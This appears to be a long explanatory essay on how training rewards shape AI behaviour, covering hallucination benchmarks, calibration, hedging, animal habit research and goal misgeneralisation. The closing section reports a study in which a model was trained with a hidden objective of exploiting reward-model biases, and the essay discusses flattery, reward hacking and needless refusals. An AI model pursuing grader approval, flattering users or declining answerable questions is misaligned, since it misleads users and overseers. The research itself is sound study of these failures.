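Some newer tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 factual questions in six domains and ranks models by right answers minus wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. This is the rule with $c = 1$, so a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. When the test appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13 on a scale from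 −100 to 100. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with a score of 44.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures guessing more directly:

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

For the SimpleQA results above, with no rule stated, this formula gives about 97 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 92 per cent for Grok 4, 86 per cent for GPT-5 and 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. So when any of the first three models lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about half the time.

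A low hallucination rate is not always good. Even a model with perfect judgement will sometimes be wrong when it gives an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be right. If $p$, the chance that an answer is right, varied evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a model that answered only when $p$ was above 0.5 would have a hallucination rate of 20 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, on the leaderboard that GPT-6 Astra led. It probably knew few of the answers, in which case it must have declined most of the test.

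A model can also get a high net score while guessing often. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on that leaderboard with 67 per cent of its answers right, so about 24 per cent were wrong and its hallucination rate was around 73 per cent. If the test had deducted 3 points for each error, the same answers would have scored about −5. Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

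### Calibration before and after post-training

A guess does less harm when the model says that it is guessing. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

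where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the total number of answers. A model that claims 90 per cent confidence in every answer and gets 60 per cent of them right has an error of 30 points.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. They read confidence from the probability that the model gave each option. They also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The calibration errors, in points, were:

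| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Accuracy improved by 3.7 points on average, while calibration error without the chat format grew by about 13 points. Yao and colleagues similarly found that post-training made models far firmer in their answers but barely more accurate on most question sets.

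Users read a model's words rather than its probabilities, and the confidence that models expressed in words was badly calibrated even before post-training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked pretrained models for their confidence as a percentage, the calibration errors ranged from 17 to 52 points. Post-training raised that range to 41 to 71 points in the chat format. Some of the overconfidence that users see therefore predates any reward, perhaps because people seldom write down their doubts in the text that models learn from.

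The researchers also showed each post-trained model a question and an answer, presenting the answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read confidence from the model's probabilities, 18 when they asked for a percentage and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "very high". For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap almost disappeared when the model stated its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces the overconfidence without retraining. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show which stage causes the problem.

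The reward model probably contributes to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models used in RLHF often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. The amplification formula applies here as it does to agreement. If raters choose the more confident wording 60 per cent of the time, that wording gets a bonus of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. A model that starts by using it half the time will use it 77 per cent of the time at $\beta = 3$.

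Rewards for checkable tasks lack this wording bias, but they can still raise a model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence also varied less across answers, so it was less useful for judging which answers to trust. Calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

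Ma and colleagues trace overconfidence to the reward, which depends only on the total probability of right answers. A policy that divides all its probability among several right answers earns as much as one that puts it all on a single right answer, so they overstate the result when they argue that the second policy is best. The reward doesn't require total certainty, but it also does nothing to stop certainty from spreading to problems that the model gets wrong.

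### Rewarding honest confidence

If a right-or-wrong reward leaves confidence unscored, an obvious remedy is to score it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and subtracted a *Brier score*, the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), therefore pays $1 - (1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. When the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

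$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also scores best by giving its most likely answer. For an answer with a 40 per cent chance of being right, stating 40 per cent scores 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty scores −0.20 on average.

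Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. The figures are in per cent for accuracy and points for calibration error:

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
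|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

In the second row, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, as expected from a model that claims near certainty every time. On the trained task, calibration improved only because the model got more answers right. On the other tasks, right-or-wrong training hardly changed accuracy and made calibration worse, because the learned confidence carried over but the skill did not. RLCR's calibration carried over less completely than that confidence did, with an error of 3 points on the trained task and 21 on the others.

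RLCR is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a model faces the same question under many different thresholds, and answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ is above the threshold $t$. A wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ each time. If each threshold has a weight of $2(1-t)$, the total scores are

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right,} \qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong,}$$

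exactly the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a general version of this result. It also shows how such training could help with the mismatch between training and deployment. The developer doesn't have to guess the cost of errors in advance, because someone who asks about a drug dose can ignore answers below 75 per cent confidence, and someone who wants a film title can accept anything above 20.

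Tan and colleagues ordered a range of reward schemes from most to least likely to produce overconfidence. The plain right-or-wrong reward comes first, which is the same whatever confidence the model states. Next come schemes that penalise overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount. RLCR is in the middle because it penalises errors of the same size equally in either direction, and the remaining schemes penalise overstating more. When the researchers trained three small models, the results tended to follow this order. The main exception was a model that often broke the required answer format. Schemes near the cautious end didn't always make a model underconfident. On one mathematics dataset, both RLCR and the most cautious scheme produced well-calibrated models.

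Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues proved that it need not, but their proof describes the best possible result of training. Ma and colleagues studied individual training updates. They showed that when a model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. In their tests, RLCR improved calibration but lost some accuracy. They proposed applying the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of right-or-wrong training and beat RLCR by 4.3 points.

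Tan and colleagues found little loss of accuracy from RLCR in most of their comparisons, but the most cautious scheme lowered accuracy on the easiest problems in one dataset from 53 to 33 per cent. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, before and after reasoning. The target for the first statement is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether the particular answer is right. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut calibration error by 52.5 per cent compared with the best method that asks for confidence only once, and accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best result. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how developers apply the reward, and is often small.

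### When the rule produces hedging

A calibration reward can cause hedging if it is weighted too heavily. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly states its probability $p$ of being right loses $p(1-p)$ on average, which is 0.25 for an answer that is as likely right as wrong. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 loses nothing. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using only the Brier score, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

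Adding a reward for right answers doesn't always fix this. If the Brier term counts double, the average reward for an honest answer is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Giving up then earns more reward than answering on any question the model will probably get wrong, as it does under the simple rule with $c = 1$. On the questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy with the double weight was 53 per cent at the easiest level and 10 per cent at the hardest, compared with 63 and 21 per cent under right-or-wrong training. On two other datasets, the double weight made almost no difference. A model trained under one of these faulty schemes might end up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

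This experiment shows that a scoring rule can teach a model to withhold answers it could have given. It used small models, though, and reward schemes the researchers expected to fail. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger because it includes before-and-after comparisons across several model families and training runs with a known reward. Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more discouraging than its predecessor comes from comparing two finished models, so it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

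Counting refusals is not enough to measure hedging, because many refusals are justified. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent of the SimpleQA questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should give its best guess, it declined only 1.5 per cent. Its right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, and its wrong answers from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Only about 9 per cent of the extra guesses were right, so declining was the better choice on average for any $c$ above about 0.1. A similar test before and after post-training would show whether training had made a model decline questions that it could have answered well.

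Qualifications are harder to measure than refusals. A test that marks only the final answer gives the same point for "Paris" and for "Paris" followed by three paragraphs of caveats. Such scoring doesn't explain why a model adds caveats, but it doesn't discourage them either. They may come from imitation, from raters who like a careful tone or from safety training. The harm appears only when someone relies on them. Suppose a right answer gains the user 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and an answer is 90 per cent likely to be right but the model's stated confidence is 60 per cent. Using an answer is worthwhile on average only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right, so the user ignores this one and gives up an average gain of 0.6 points.

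In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) count both a model that hedges every reply and one that is always certain as badly calibrated. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as the model's confidence or as a correct answer in open-ended replies. A developer who wanted to penalise needless caveats in medical advice, for example, would first have to decide which caveats the patient needed.

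## Habit and goal-directed action in animals and learning machines

Raters and scoring rules explain why flattery, guessing and hedging are rewarded during training, but not why models continue them once the rewards stop. Psychologists have studied that question in rats since at least the early 1980s. They mainly use the outcome devaluation test, in which an experimenter makes a reward worthless and then watches whether the animal keeps working for it.

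The test helps decide between two old theories of what reward teaches. Edward Tolman thought that an animal learns what its action leads to. If so, it should stop when it no longer wants the outcome, or when the action no longer produces it (Drummond and Niv, 2024). Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. The reward itself is not part of that link, so an animal that learned this way should keep responding after the reward has lost its value, at least until it responds again and experiences the change.

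### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets.

Although withholding food in that last step also discourages pressing, it prevents the rat from learning by experience that pressing now produces something nasty. If pellets still arrived, any kind of learner would eventually stop. Without them, the rat can only react to the change by combining two facts it learned separately: the lever produces pellets, and pellets are now disgusting.

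A rat might also press less because the illness upset it, or because no food came. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) addressed this by giving every rat two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and one given free. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and the other to dislike the free food. In the test without food, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the other group. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

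A rat that presses a lever less once the food it earns is spoiled is acting on what it expects to get. Adams reported in 1982 that moderately trained rats pressed less for spoiled food, but heavily trained rats kept pressing. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a *habit*, meaning a response that is triggered by a situation and does not adjust to the current value of its outcome. This sense is narrower than the everyday one, because a rat that presses often and easily doesn't have a habit if it stops as soon as the food goes bad.

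Heavy training doesn't always produce habits. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Some evidence also suggests that entering the food compartment, the last action before eating, stays sensitive when lever pressing does not. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) points out that many devaluation studies found no habit after extensive training. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that the effect of overtraining does not always replicate in animals.

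### Stored values and recomputed values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, described the two kinds of behaviour in the language of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores a single number for each action, its expected reward, and adjusts it after each attempt. When the reward follows immediately, the adjustment is

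$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the stored value, $r$ the reward just received and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The number records how good the action has been, but not whether it led to pellets or sugar water. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and works out the value when it has to choose:

$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, v(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ produces outcome $o$, and $v(o)$ is what that outcome is worth now.

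Suppose pressing a lever has always delivered food worth 1, another activity is worth 0.3, and the food then becomes worthless. A model-free learner starts with a stored value of 1 for pressing. If it always picks the action with the higher value and has a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value after $n$ unrewarded presses is $0.9^n$. This is 0.31 after 11 presses and 0.28 after 12, so the learner switches after 12 presses. A model-based learner that knows the food is worthless calculates a value of 0 for pressing and switches before it presses again. If the model-free learner's learning rate is 0, its stored value stays at 1 and it never switches.

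The delay depends heavily on the learning rate $\alpha$. Switching takes 4 trials at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 120 at $\alpha = 0.01$. A language model whose weights stay fixed between updates has a learning rate of 0 during that time, regardless of user complaints.

The example also shows why the rat experiment works. When a rat falls ill after eating pellets in its home cage, it isn't pressing the lever, so the lever's stored value doesn't change. During the test, unrewarded presses lower that value equally for rats that dislike the pellets and rats that still want them. If stored values alone controlled behaviour, the two groups would press at the same rate. Any difference must come from the rats' knowledge of what the lever produces.

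### Why overtraining needs a further explanation

This simple learner doesn't explain why heavily trained rats behave differently from moderately trained ones. If the stored value starts at 0 and every press earns 1, it reaches 0.995 after 50 presses and is practically 1 after 500. If the food becomes worthless at either point, the learner takes 12 trials to switch. It fails to respond to the devaluation even after brief training, when real rats do respond. A model-based learner has the opposite problem, because it responds to devaluation however long it was trained.

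Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both methods and uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training, the model-based estimate is less uncertain because a single observation immediately informs the value of every action that leads up to it. Stored values are updated only one step back at a time, so they need more experience to become accurate. Later, both methods have plenty of data, but planning adds some error at each step of the calculation, while recalling a stored value adds none. For the lever press, which is two steps from the food, the stored value eventually becomes more reliable.

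In simulations, this rule reproduced the change from goal-directed pressing to habit, as well as the two exceptions. Entering the food compartment is only one step from eating, so planning stays accurate enough to keep control. With two actions and two foods, the animal has less experience of each, and the model treats old experience as less relevant because the world may have changed. The stored values therefore never become reliable enough to take over. On this account, a habit is a sensible way to act in a familiar setting and does harm only when the stored value doesn't reflect a change.

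Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, focus on the time planning takes. While an animal plans, it misses reward it could have earned by acting. It should therefore plan only when better information is likely to improve its choice by more than the reward it misses. As training makes stored values more precise, planning improves choices less. This fits the finding that rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look each way before choosing, but do so less after long training.

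Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that habits don't store value at all. In their theory, which Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, summarise and build on, habit strength grows through repetition. In a simple version, each press changes the strength $H$ of the pressing habit by

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha_H\,(1 - H)$$

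and no reward appears in the formula. With a slow rate of $\alpha_H = 0.01$, the strength is 0.39 after 50 presses and 0.99 after 500. Overtraining therefore continues to strengthen the habit long after the stored value in the earlier example has levelled off.

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial on this research, notes that model-free learning and classic habit theory both explain behaviour by past rewards rather than current goals. They differ on what happens after the reward ends. In model-free learning, an unrewarded press lowers $Q$, the learned value of pressing, while in habit theory it raises $H$, the strength of the habit. A habit built from repetition alone would therefore continue without reward and weaken only if the animal did something else.

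In Zhang and colleagues' own model, the possible responses race towards a threshold. Habit gives the usual response a head start, and current goals determine how fast each response advances. The model therefore needs no separate mechanism to choose between habit and planning. It also predicts that a strong habit leaves goals less time to affect the decision.

A single system, rather than two, may be enough to produce the effect. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated a learner that plans a few steps ahead and uses a stored estimate for everything beyond that. They trained it for between 1 and 40 sessions and then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1. The more sessions the learner had completed, the less its pressing fell. It quickly learned what each action leads to, but the stored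 estimate took many more sessions to form and gradually gained influence.

Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behaviour, so the pattern alone can't identify the mechanism. Studies of rats with brain damage provide separate evidence. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal lobe, are insensitive even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues took these results as evidence for two separable systems and against theories that blend planning with stored values.

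### Disputes over human habits

Evidence that overtraining creates habits is much weaker in people than in animals. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), volunteers pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, described this as the only such demonstration in humans and reported five failed attempts to produce the same effect.

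| Experiment | People | Purpose of the response | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | 72 | Avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | 43 | Earn points | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 3A | 64 | Earn snacks | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
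| 3B | 51 | Earn snacks | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist, and extra training made no significant difference. The noise experiment gave one borderline result, but the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least.

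The two snack experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In New York, devaluation produced a gap of 0.66 presses per second between the two foods after one day of training and 0.84 after three days. In Amsterdam, the gaps were 1.41 and 1.39. If overtraining had created habits, the gap would have shrunk.

De Wit and colleagues' participants still made some responses for devalued outcomes, and longer training might have had an effect, so the researchers did not conclude that people lack habits. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. They also note that the test cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, since either can make a person keep responding.

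Two later studies, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, again found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But most of their participants kept pressing for a snack even when they had just eaten their fill of it. Both teams argued that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*: many participants still wanted the snack. Some may have been full but planned to eat it later, and others may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment. In the earlier example, suppose that eating lowers the snack's value from 1 to 0.5 instead of to 0. A model-based learner whose alternative is worth 0.3 will rightly keep pressing, and an experimenter who thinks the snack is worthless will call this a habit.

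To test this idea, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to the participant's pay. After training, participants received a message saying that gold would now reduce their pay. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 fell into a group that clearly adjusted its pressing, and many of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. Extra training again did not make people less flexible. Of those with three days of training, 77 per cent were in the clearly flexible group, compared with 56 per cent of those with one day.

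The participants who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant. The correlation between the effectiveness of devaluation and the change in pressing was 0.32, and the researchers found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the two earlier datasets. These correlations are modest, and the new experiment had no comparison group that worked for snacks and ate until full. The experiment shows that weak devaluation can make goal-directed action look like a habit, but not how much of the earlier persistence was due to weak devaluation.

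Better evidence for human habits comes from experiments that limit thinking time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe one by Hardwick and colleagues, in which people learned to respond to four signals and then had to change their responses to two of them. People with four days of practice made more of the old responses than people with a single session, but only when they had to answer quickly. Overtraining may therefore create habits that people can override when they have time to think. If so, a devaluation test that lets people answer at their own pace would often miss these habits.

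### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) examined a similar question in artificial agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to play CoinRun, an arcade-style game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach.

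The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It collected the coin only slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have by accident. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on.

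Varied training greatly reduced the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test, and a larger share helped further. A little variety was not enough in another game, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The researchers first kept the cheese in the top right corner and then let its position vary within a region around that corner. Agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

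The CoinRun failure has a different cause from the one usually given for flattery. CoinRun's designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, and the agent that ran past the coin scored badly on that reward. Flattery that raters prefer scores well on the training reward, so the fault lies in the reward. More varied training conversations would not correct it if raters kept choosing the flattering answers.

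It is harder to say whether the CoinRun agent had a habit or a wrong goal. It coped with levels it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a memorised series of moves. In another test, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. This suggests that it wasn't trying to get to the wall either. "Move right" describes this behaviour well, but it could be either a goal or a habit.

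During training, one part of the agent's network, the critic, predicts future reward, and another part, the actor, chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions near the end wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was visible. Yet the actor ran on through the wall, away from the positions with the highest values. The actor's behaviour therefore didn't depend on the critic's values, which had helped to train it, much as Thorndike thought a response could continue without reference to its reward.

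Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable the agent's path through the environment would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary program. In a simple grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, but only 0.07 for a path that started from a new position and got stuck. However, behaviour can look purposeful without depending on the present value of the outcome. A rat with a lever-pressing habit, for example, might also find its way to the lever from any corner of the cage.

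In the CoinRun experiment, the coin kept its value and only the action needed to reach it changed. This is closer to a test of Tolman's other prediction, that an animal should stop an action that no longer produces the outcome. The agent failed that test even though it could see the coin's new position. A true devaluation test would make the coin or the right-hand end worthless, inform the agent, and see whether it still ran there. Because the agent took in only the images on the screen, the researchers had no way to inform it of a change in value except by training it again. The experiment shows that training had not taught the agent to seek the coin reliably, but it can't show whether the agent had learned a habit or a different goal.

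### What the distinction predicts

The two explanations predict different behaviour in any trained system, whether animal, person or machine. A system that pursues a wrong goal should find a new route if the usual one is blocked, and should stop if the goal loses its value. A system with a habit should keep giving the usual response wherever the usual situation appears. The table extends these predictions to the other mechanisms, assuming that the learner finds out about the change separately from the situation that triggers the behaviour.

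| What drives the behaviour | News that the outcome is worthless | Repeated experience of the worthless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value, learning on | No immediate change | Gradual decline |
| Stored value, learning off | No change | No change |
| Habit strength from repetition | No immediate change | No decline from disappointment alone |
| Planning, and the news changes the outcome's value | Immediate change | Change already made |
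| Planning, but the outcome still seems valuable | No change | Change once the system revises the value |

The middle column describes the instructed form of the test, in which the subject is only told that the outcome has lost its value. Keramati and colleagues note that verbal instructions can change what the goal-directed system knows without changing stored values. The instructed test is quick and needs no spoiled food, but the behaviour is expected to continue under several rows of the table, including the one for a subject who plans but doesn't believe or understand the news. If the behaviour then declines gradually, that also needs careful interpretation, because animals can resume a response that seemed to have disappeared.

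*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) reports a version of the instructed test that checks whether players understood the instruction. Ninety people played an online game for gold and silver coins worth 25 cents each, and paid 1 cent for every choice. After 200 trials, the game stopped showing them the results of their choices, which prevented new learning. Four trials later, players saw a message that one of their containers was full, so further coins of that colour would earn them nothing. To check that they had understood, the researchers gave each player four seconds to pick up coins freely from a display of both colours. A player who left the worthless coins in the display but kept paying to win them in the game showed a sign of habit.

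The game also measured how each person learned. Each choice usually led to one picture and sometimes to another, and whichever picture appeared might then pay a coin. Suppose a choice led to the less usual picture and that picture paid. A model-free learner would repeat the choice because it had just earned a reward. A model-based learner would tend to switch, because the other choice was more likely to lead to that picture.

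People who showed more model-based learning responded more to the news that the container was full, while the strength of their model-free learning had no detectable relation to their response. A subject who fails the instructed test may therefore lack planning rather than have an especially strong habit. Similarly, a machine agent that carries on after such news may have no means of using it.

Passing the test can also be ambiguous. The table is based on the assumption that news about the outcome is separate from the situation that triggers the behaviour. When a system that reads instructions, such as a language model, is told that conditions have changed, the news is part of the situation. It changes the input $x$, so a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ can give a different answer even though its weights are fixed. The system may have worked out the consequences, or training may have directly rewarded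 a change of behaviour after that kind of message.

Adams and Dickinson's design suggests a way to separate these possibilities. An experimenter could train a system to earn two unfamiliar tokens through two different actions, then tell it that one token is worthless, without mentioning either action. A system that has learned only to obey direct instructions would have no instruction about which action to drop. To drop the right action and keep the other, it would have to connect the action with its token and the token with its new value, as the rats did with the lever and the spoiled food.

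## What a language model learns from reward, and how far it spreads

A language model in training receives scores, much as a rat in an experiment receives food. The model may learn only which answers to give, or it may also learn that a grader prefers those answers and give them for that reason. If training rewarded an assistant for praising weak business plans, its behaviour would look the same in both cases until its situation changed. Rewarding praise may also change the kind of character the model plays, which would affect much more than its answers about business plans.

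### Three accounts of what reward leaves behind

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training with reward does not normally produce a system that wants reward. In policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, reward is a number that sets how much an update raises or lowers the probability of an answer. The model need not see or predict that number. On this account, training reinforces a set of responses, each tied to the kind of situation in which it scored well. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A chatbot that flatters only because flattery scored well in training does not meet that definition. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*,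 the writer gwern disagrees and holds that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

A model could instead learn to pursue whatever its grader scores highly. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training strengthens any internal pattern that leads to high-scoring behaviour, and that a habit of working out what will score well can succeed on every task. A patchwork of narrower tendencies does worse whenever training moves to something new. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no reasoning about a further purpose. But the behavioural selection essay treats reward-seeking as only one possibility. A patchwork could score just as well if training uses only a few kinds of reward, and much of current models' behaviour still comes from pretraining.

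The third account, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026), proposes that a model learns in pretraining to play many different characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, and why a model trained to use archaic bird names said that the United States had 38 states. In each case, a person who did one of these things would be more likely to do the other.

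Suppose that training has rewarded praise for business plans. The accounts then predict different things when conditions change:

| Change in deployment | Reinforced responses | Reward-seeking | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user shares a poem instead of a plan | Praise, if the request resembles those in training | Praise, if the model expects it to score well | Praise, if training made the Assistant a flatterer in general |
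| The model learns that graders now prefer frankness | Praise continues | Praise stops | Praise continues, unless the news changes the character |
| Nothing suggests that anyone is scoring | Praise continues | Hard to predict, with no score to pursue | Praise continues |

The accounts can also be true together. A model might seek reward on programming tasks but repeat reinforced responses in conversation, or the Assistant might be a character who likes to please graders. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that people often fail to distinguish *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) from the motives behind it. Several motives can produce the same exploit but lead to different actions after release.

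### A model that learned what graders like

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model to pursue its grader's approval. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up news articles, research abstracts and company memos that presented these biases as real. They then trained it, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to exploit 47 of the biases. They held back the other five and removed from the fine-tuning data any example in which one of those could have applied.

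After fine-tuning, the model also exploited the five held-back biases far more often than before. Nobody had rewarded those behaviours, so reinforcement of specific responses can't explain them.

The researchers also tested biases that were absent from the model's training. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing blocks of computer code, even where the code serves no purpose. When they then asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a pointless code block. To check whether the model would follow any preference it read about, they also tried articles that attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. Before the model was trained to exploit biases, it followed the preferences attributed to reward models no more than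 those attributed to the other groups. As that training went on, it increasingly favoured those attributed to reward models.

When the researchers left out only the made-up documents from training, the unrewarded behaviours were much rarer. Rewarding 47 unusual behaviours was therefore not enough to produce the full effect, which also depended on the information about graders in those documents.

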